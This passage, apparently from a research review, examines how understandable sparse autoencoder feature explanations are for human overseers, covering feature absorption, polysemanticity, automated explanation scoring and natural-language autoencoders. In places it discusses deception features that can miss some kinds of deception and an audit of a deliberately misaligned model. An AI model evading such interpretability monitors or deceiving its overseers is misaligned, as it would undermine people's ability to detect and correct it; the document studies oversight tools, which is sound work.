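They then compared autoencoders that rebuilt images of handwritten digits equally well. Those with many active features had learned dots and fragments, while those with very few had learned whole digits, much like the images in the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features were pen strokes that several digits share. People would probably find strokes the easiest of the three to name and reuse.

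But an overseer has to learn what the dictionary entries mean, unlike the friend in this story, which is a computer and only has to receive the dictionary once. The formula also counts the bits needed to send the activity rather than the words needed to explain it. To account for a single GPT-2 token, an overseer would have to read 65 labels.

Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition for human readers called *independent additivity*, under which the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader might have to consider how features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs of them.

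The same approach can tell when a split is worthwhile. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can have a feature for each, or it can have three features: A without B, B without A, and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because it needs only one when A and B coincide. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours it. The bit count depends on how often they coincide. Sending whether a feature with probability p is active takes, on average,

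H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens, and the split raises the total slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they coincide on 8% of tokens, it lowers the total to 0.69. So the split saves bits only when the combination is common. For a reader it has another cost, because "A" has become "A without B", and Salatas and Bourne's students found rules of that form much harder to learn than a plain "and" or "or".

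### What it costs to keep features pure

Training could instead penalise features that mix concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out what this would cost. They assume a known list of true concepts, each with its own direction in the model's activity, and define three quantities. The *rate* R is the average number of active features. The *distortion* D is the average squared error of the rebuilt activity. *Polysemanticity* is

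P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max_ℓ c²ᵢℓ)

where m is the number of features and cᵢℓ is the cosine similarity between feature i and concept ℓ, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature that lines up with one concept adds nothing to the sum. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it adds 0.5.

Mencattini and colleagues focus on the lowest rate that an autoencoder can reach while keeping distortion below a limit D₀ and polysemanticity below a limit P₀. They prove that tightening P₀ can never lower this rate. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a stricter limit leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from.

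To say more about the size of the cost, they assume that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and that features are made of whole concepts. Every perfectly pure autoencoder then satisfies

R + D = the average number of concepts present

so it can lower its distortion only by raising its rate by the same amount. A mixed feature can do better, because it restores two concepts for the price of one active feature. If the best autoencoder at some rate is a mixed one, a pure autoencoder needs a higher rate to match its distortion.

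A dictionary with room for only two features cannot give each of three concepts, i, j and k, its own feature. A pure autoencoder could keep j and k and drop i, while another could merge i and j into one feature and keep k. If both features can be active at once, merging gives a lower error exactly when j occurs more often with i than without it. So if formal tone usually comes with legal language, one feature for both gives a lower error than a feature for formal tone alone. In an experiment with 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, stricter limits on mixing led to higher distortion, a higher rate or both, as predicted.

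Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data, not a better architecture or optimiser. This is a strong conclusion from a toy model whose dictionary is too small for its concepts. Their polysemanticity measure, P, also treats all mixtures of concepts alike. A feature for formal legal language scores as badly as one for islands and carousels, even though an overseer could easily use "formal legal language" as an explanation.

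They also used the theorem to check nine existing measures on real autoencoders. If one autoencoder has both a lower rate and lower distortion than another, an accurate measure should rate it as more mixed. A popular measure based on explanations written and judged by language models gave the opposite ranking in 89% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. However, the theorem describes the best possible autoencoder under each limit, and trained ones may fall short of it. The features of the autoencoders with lower rate and distortion could also have been easier to explain, as the measure indicated.

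### Exceptions behind a tidy label

A larger dictionary can also produce features that look simple but have hidden exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that seem to detect a token's first letter. Some had split harmlessly. For example, one autoencoder had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". Both features have short explanations that a reader can easily combine.

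Another autoencoder had a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, that effect disappeared. They call this *feature absorption*, because the specific feature has taken on part of the general feature's function.

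The cause is again the reward for sparsity. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder that includes the letter in the word's feature can reconstruct the same activity with one active feature instead of two. The researchers reproduced this effect with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept switched off whenever the specific one was present.

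Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it, so enlarging the dictionary to get simpler labels tends to make the labels less accurate. The full explanation of the S feature would be "starts with S, except 'short' and any other word whose own feature has absorbed the letter". A reader can't identify those other words from the label, or by looking only at texts that activate the S feature. Similarly, if one kind of deception had its own feature, a general deception feature used as a warning might not activate on that kind.

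Combining features can't always fix this. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider groups of features that must all be active together. With the standard ReLU design, such a group picks out a convex region of the model's activity, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the region. Suppose the points for birds lie among those for other animals. Any convex region containing all the other animals will also contain some birds, so no such group can pick out "animals except birds". Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does not always remove polysemanticity.

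Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in a hierarchy instead. The sender first transmits whether "animal" is active and then, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "any other animal". It would also be easier for a reader to understand, because the explanation of "animal" would need no exceptions. But a bird would activate two features rather than one, so an autoencoder trained only for sparsity would never learn the hierarchy, and researchers would have to build it into the design.

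### The features that do the most work

An average over a dictionary can hide problems in the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose judging a dictionary by whether its features form a set of *atomic interpretable units*, the basic items an explanation can refer to without breaking them down further. They derive five requirements. Each feature should stand for one concept, no two should stand for the same concept, and together they should cover all the concepts that matter. No feature should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any one input.

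To test the one-concept requirement, Zhang and Wang rank features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activity. In their test, a language model reads a feature's explanation and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activity, then orders the texts by activity. The score is the share of trials in which the order is perfect. Guessing would score one in six on average.

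This design avoids a weakness of yes-or-no tests on random text. Suppose a feature responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles, and the explanation mentions only Socrates. A random sample will probably contain neither, so predicting that the feature is inactive on every text can earn the explanation a perfect score.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. Explanations of the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and was absent in two of the seven types of autoencoder, but 65% of the autoencoders showed it. It persisted in a smaller check with longer instructions for writing the explanations, so brief instructions probably don't account for it. A language model scored the explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence about human readers.

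Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. In one autoencoder, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but when the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activity, both usually made the same next word more likely. Labels that describe only the inputs can be short and correct, but an overseer who read these two would think the features were different and miss that they usually have the same effect.

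### A language with more operations

Some explanations can be made much shorter by keeping the same features and changing the language used to describe them. Suppose a feature is active when at least three of five properties are present. In disjunctive normal form, this takes ten cases with three literals each, or 30 literals. Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, found that one standard encoding still takes 29 literals, even with extra variables, and that a decision tree needs 19 yes-or-no questions. They add operators such as "at least", "at most" and "exactly" to the language, which shortens the rule to five literals and one operator.

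This rule also takes less work to apply. A reader who goes through the ten cases encounters each property six times, while a reader who counts checks each property at most once. Three properties are enough to justify either answer, since "yes" needs three present and "no" needs three absent. The rule is therefore fairly interpretable by Cooper and colleagues' standard.

Counting properties doesn't make them easier to recognise, but it makes missing one matter less when an input has more properties than the rule requires. Suppose a rule requires at least three of five properties, and a reader notices each property that is present 72% of the time, about the rate for eight concepts in the photograph experiment, and never imagines one that is absent. If all five are present, the reader will correctly accept the input 86% of the time, compared with 19% if the rule had required all five. If only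 three are present, the reader has to notice every one and will succeed 37% of the time.

Other short rules are no easier to apply than their long versions. "An odd number of these five properties are present" is about as short as "at least three", but a reader always has to judge all five properties to apply it, and any single mistake reverses the answer. The three-property version of this rule is Type VI, the hardest of the classic category problems.

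These results come from calculations, without experiments on readers. Rosenberg and colleagues were inspired by medical checklists, but they measure interpretability by counting literals and operators. In *BOOLXLLM*, Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang (2026) use a language model to translate such rules into everyday language, but they also rely on proxies such as the number of literals.

Their main example shows that these translations can add reasons that aren't in the original rule. The rule predicts that a bank's customer will sign up for a product if the last call lasted more than 550 seconds, the previous contact was at most 100 days ago, or the month is March. The translation is several times longer and suggests that customers may have had more money in March because of tax refunds. Nothing in the rule supports this, although Cheng and colleagues argue that tying the language model to an explicit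 rule keeps its explanations faithful.

### New words for a model's concepts

Some features may be hard to describe because English has no word for what they detect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts. They accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible. But if English had no word for "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

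A useful new word has to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to come up often, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around someone's table. Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would make researchers less likely to see familiar concepts where there are none. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers named after sentiment because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new name would remind people that it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment. The same might be true of the "starts with S" feature, since its familiar label could lead readers to assume that it covers "short".

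To show how this could work, the researchers added new words to a Gemma model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words were for things people wanted from the model. One made it much better at writing answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied.

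The third word went in the opposite direction, from the model to people. The researchers trained it on answers that Gemma had scored highly, so that it would stand for the kind of answer Gemma rates as good. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. One of the "not good" answers, to a request for a tiramisu recipe, was a refusal on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so this example is a clue to what the word means. But nobody tested whether people who had seen such examples could predict which answers Gemma would score highly.

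Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Overseers still have to read a coined word's definition, and readers of the alien rules were slower when concepts had separate, invented names. Without a definition, overseers must learn the word from examples, as participants did in the classic experiments.

Replacing a list with a new word can also make an explanation shorter without making it easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues treat any set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept, so whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which concepts people already have. By that logic, coining one word for islands, canopies and carousels would give the feature a single meaning. But learning the word wouldn't help an overseer predict what else activates the feature.

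### Learning to think in exclusive-or

People can also acquire new operations. *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought* (Tano, Romano and colleagues, 2018) tested this with exclusive-or, which doesn't seem to be as basic as ordinary "or" for most people. Participants saw 16 objects, one for each on/off combination of four coloured lights, with the members of a category marked. They then had to pick out the members from a shuffled, unmarked display. They repeated this until they made no mistakes.

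Of the 44 people in the analysis, 23 practised on three exclusive-or concepts, such as "exactly one of these two lights is on". The other 21 practised on concepts with ordinary "or". Everyone then learned the same two new concepts, in the same order:

| New concept | After exclusive-or practice | After ordinary "or" practice |
|---|---|---|
| one light is on, and exactly one of two others | 111 s | 214 s |
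| one light is on, and at least one of two others | 143 s | 76 s |

The concept in the top row takes three literals instead of five when the language includes exclusive-or. People who had practised exclusive-or learned the concept in about half the time. Tano and colleagues conclude that these people had added exclusive-or to the operations they think with. The session lasted about 21 minutes and included three practice concepts.

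The same people took almost twice as long as the other participants on the ordinary "or" concept. Tano and colleagues think they had come to expect exclusive-or and looked for it even when it was absent. But the experiment had no group without practice, so the other participants may have been quick because they had practised "or". If Tano and colleagues are right, training overseers on one kind of explanation could slow them down on others. The effect would probably be smaller for an overseer who has the rule in writing.

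### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Some concepts may be teachable even when nobody can put them into words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach some of its concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

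The researchers first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activity that separated the line of play it chose from lines it considered and rejected. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. This produced many candidate concepts, most of which they discarded.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this earlier version on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Another filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the concepts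 passed both filters.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
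| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one study position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The bishop would retreat to the square a grandmaster had originally chosen for it, but the pawn's advance would have weakened Black's position. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying and two of four new ones afterwards.

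The improvement is encouraging but only weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The puzzles in the final test were different and may have been easier. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues controlled for that in the student network by comparing it with one trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Sometimes a player mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which suggests that the players found it easier to recognise an idea than to trust it.

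The selection also limits what the study can show about a model's concepts in general. The filter depended on a network's existing knowledge and how well it learned, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how many concepts are beyond people. But an overseer can't work only with teachable concepts, because the filter might remove a feature that matters for safety.

Training also takes time. Tano and colleagues' participants spent an average of 167 seconds on each concept. At that rate, learning a dictionary of 16,000 features from examples would take about 740 hours, even if people forgot nothing. Training makes more sense for an operation such as exclusive-or or "at least three of five", which an overseer could learn once and use in many explanations, or for the few features that come up repeatedly in an audit.

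## What is left for people to understand when software does the checking?

Language models already write most feature explanations and usually check them too. If software can also apply the explanations, people may never need to read most of them, and it would hardly matter if some were too long for a person to follow. Whether overseers can rely on software to do this work depends on what the automated checks measure.

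### How a language model scores an explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open-source system that describes millions of features and scores the descriptions. The system records where each feature is active in 10 million tokens of text, then gives a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature and has it describe the pattern. It scores the description by having a language model use it to predict the feature's activity on new passages.

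The prediction can take several forms:

| Test | What the language model predicts | Correlation with people's ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | how active the feature is on each token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | 0.69 | $676 |

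People rated, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted various passages. The ratings show whether an explanation seemed right to people, but nobody had to use it to predict anything.

Checking explanations costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features would cost $200. At the prices in the table, scoring the explanations by detection would cost about $5,900.

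### Explanations from experiments and from weights

That system writes an explanation once and then grades it, whereas Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, revises its explanations as it goes. It starts with the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model and looks at the result. It then accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries another text.

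Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature explanations, on ten features from each of 12 layers in three models. They tested whether texts written from an explanation activated the feature, and SAGE averaged 0.59 while Neuronpedia averaged 0.30. The gap was smaller for predicting activity on existing texts, where accuracy was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. SAGE had an advantage on the first measure because it had already used texts of that kind to choose its explanations.

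Its explanations can be hard for a person to understand. The full description of the "can't" feature adds that it is "orthography/punctuation/newline robust", with "occasional spillover". The second phrase means there are exceptions, but the description doesn't specify them.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain a new feature without using texts that activate it. They add the feature's direction to a language model's activity while it processes a fixed prompt, and the model generates an explanation. They trained the model's later layers to do this on up to 48,000 explanations from Neuronpedia, then used a second language model to judge whether the new explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version's explanations agreed for 52.3% of a broad sample of features, 56.1% of a sample that had passed stricter quality checks, and 80.5% of a set with low index numbers,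 which the autoencoder's training favours. When the later layers were not trained, agreement was 2.5% or less on all three.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, because Neuronpedia's can be wrong. Some disagreements may be improvements. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new system wrote "forever", the word on which the feature's activation consistently peaked.

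### What a high score shows

A detection score is usually an average of two shares:

score = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

An explanation scores 0.90 if it correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 90% of those that don't. But Paulo and colleagues say that a feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages. So out of 10,000 ordinary passages, at most about one activates the feature, and the explanation also fits about 1,000 that don't. An overseer who expected the feature to be active wherever the explanation fits would be wrong about more than 99.9% of those passages.

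A rule that ignores the explanation can also score well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia. Within each test, every inactive passage had the same number of marked tokens, and inactive passages averaged more marks than active ones (3.6 against 1.9). A rule that was given the count for inactive passages, and answered "yes" to every passage with a different count, scored 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. A rule that was not given the count still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

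Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of explanations are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the explanation can beat it. Chen therefore proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every such rule on the same test and the advantage disappears when the explanations are shuffled. One scoring model came close to this standard on passages cut at random points. Its predictions correlated with real activity at 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

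Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the wording of the explanations and the model that wrote them. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring features from one random draw of passages overlapped with the top ten from another draw no more than expected by chance. An overseer who read only the ten best-scoring explanations would mostly be reading a random selection.

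Fuzzing was the test that agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but it was the least reliable when van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations. Only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores came from stable differences between features, compared with 82% for detection in one model and 93% in the other.

Even a reliable score wouldn't show that a feature matters to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder, such as the directions of its features, at random values during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An explanation can apparently describe a feature accurately even when the feature is largely an artifact of the autoencoder.

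### Features that miss what their labels describe

A feature labelled "harmful requests" might fail to activate on half of all harmful requests. A detection test with random inactive passages could easily miss this, because it may not include any of those requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these gaps. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. They left the feature's label out of the prompt because including it had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They suspect this happened because the labels were often too general.

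Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to at most two in ten. To check whether bad passages had caused the failures, people compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating passages.

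The 6% could be an underestimate. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features but dropped about four-fifths of them, mostly because they were rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They found that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a "starts with S" feature fails to respond to "short". According to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures of automated interpretation, scoring features one at a time misses absorption because each feature looks fine in isolation.

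A label can also describe a feature's inputs correctly but leave out its effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights to calculate which next tokens a feature makes more likely. They call a feature semantic if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar representations in the model and stand out from the other tokens. In two Gemma models, 24% and 26% of features passed. These shares depend on their chosen cutoffs, and a feature for a broad idea such as deception could fail because its words are spelled differently. Still, the calculation predicted real effects. In at least 88% of pairs, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that failed.

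Some features are easy to describe only by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6, so a person who kept only high-scoring explanations would discard it, even though one word describes its effect.

Overseers may also struggle to control a model through its features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's best-known demonstrations on an open model. They could find features and steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, how strongly they changed a feature, and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

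### The case for leaving the check to software

All of these faults are in the tests, and better tests could fix many of them. Suppose a feature has 40 unrelated cases. A person can't use an explanation that lists them all, but software could compare it with a million transcripts and report the matches. Shortening the explanation for a human reader would only make it less accurate. On this view, people need to understand what the software found but not how it found it.

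Some of the best evidence for this comes from an Anthropic paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe in words the model's activity at a single token, and another to rebuild the activity from the description. In one experiment, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read these descriptions were better at finding the root cause than agents that couldn't.

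In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. Anyone can see the problem in those training examples without reading the descriptions.

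Delegating checks to software is much safer for finding problems than for ruling them out, because a person can inspect what the software finds. If it reports that a model has no features related to deception, there is nothing to inspect. The overseer then has to know which descriptions the software searched, what it counted as deception and how often the features miss what their labels describe.

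Instead of reading the 40 cases, an overseer could ask the software questions about them, such as whether they include lying about test results. This would help with any kind of deception the overseer thinks of. But knowing some of the cases doesn't help the overseer guess the others, so the answers to a few questions reveal little about the rest.

Rewarding software for writing explanations that other software can use may also make those explanations worse for people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activity. They keep the descriptions readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from them.

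In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated this training on three open models. As the rebuilt activity became more accurate, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing errors. An index combining the two correlated with accuracy at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave several contradictory, invented names.

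More than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions from the four systems that Anthropic had released were unsupported or false, but the descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the source texts, on matters such as topic and tense. A reader can learn from a description that a text is about somebody's real name, but will be misled if they believe the name it gives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and repeated claims, and distrust the details.

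This decline may be avoidable. Lek and colleagues limited it by changing what the training rewarded, while keeping most of the gain in useful information. More training doesn't always help the software's users either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that performance improved on every auditing task at first, but that long training could make it worse on some.

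### Do language models share human limits?

The case for delegation depends on software being able to handle explanations too complex for people. But language models have some of the same difficulties as people in discovering rules.

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) taught four language models an invented word, "bnik". A model might read that Alice has 3 of 10 apples, which isn't bnik, and then that she has 10 of 15, which is. After 20 examples, it had to judge whether a new case was bnik. They measured the complexity of each meaning by counting the operations in its shortest definition. "Less than 5" has one, while "between 5 and 10" has three, because it joins two comparisons with an "and".

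As the number of operations rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for the largest model and from 83% to 66% for one of the smaller ones. Guessing would give 50%. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each figure comes from only five averages, and the largest model's result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The concepts were all about numbers. The models are more than two years old, so current ones would probably do better.

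Later work has found closer similarities. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a written version of the "wudsy" task. The models' answers matched people's at least as well as the best earlier Bayesian models did. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe experiments in which small neural networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". They conjecture that sufficiently general learners, including people, find the same meanings easy or hard to learn, though they accept that this can be true only of fairly natural sets of meanings.

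These results are about learning from examples, which is what a language model does when it writes an explanation. A model that learns short rules more easily may give one even when the feature is more complicated, as people did in the amoeba experiments. That would keep explanations readable but make them less accurate.

Even if people and language models find the same rules hard to discover, people could be much worse at applying long ones. A simple program can apply a formula with 30 literals without a mistake. A language model applying 40 loosely worded cases might do worse, but none of these three studies tested that.

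### A score that takes the reader into account

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore length, although they believe that shorter explanations are generally more useful. The formula for detection shows what can go wrong. Suppose a feature has ten unrelated cases, each behind 10% of its active passages, and that the descriptions of the cases never fit an inactive passage. An explanation that lists k of the cases scores

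½ × (k/10 + 1)

The score is 0.55 for one case, 0.65 for three and 1.00 for all ten. The complete list always scores highest, even if nobody can check it.

A length penalty of 0.06 per case would change this. None of the ten cases would be worth including, because each adds only 0.05. The system would then report that the feature has no good short explanation, which is more useful to an overseer than the list. Another feature might have a first case that covers half of its active passages, a second that covers a quarter, a third that covers an eighth, and so on. The first three cases add 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so they are worth including, but the fourth adds only 0.031. The explanation would stop at three cases and still score 0.94 before the penalty.

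But software can't determine how large the penalty for length should be, because that depends on how much people can understand. Length is also a crude measure of difficulty, since a short explanation can still relate too many things at once.

Trials would measure understanding directly if they compared people who have an explanation with people who have seen only examples. Chen's shuffled explanations would make a good third condition because they would show how much people can guess from the passages alone. At ten seconds a passage and 20 passages per explanation, one person could test 200 explanations in about 11 hours. A dictionary of 16,000 features would take almost 900 hours, so people could test only a sample, and a language model would have to estimate the results for the rest.

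In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini's predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between them was only 0.74, so the match is weaker evidence that a model can stand in for people than the 97.3% suggests. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, people expected the feature to be active on only about 5% of the texts, and a model that always answered "inactive" would have matched them about 95% of the time. The explanations were also meant to be concise. A model that agrees with people about short explanations may still predict accurately from a long one that people can't follow, so testing it as a substitute would require explanations long enough that people predict poorly from them.
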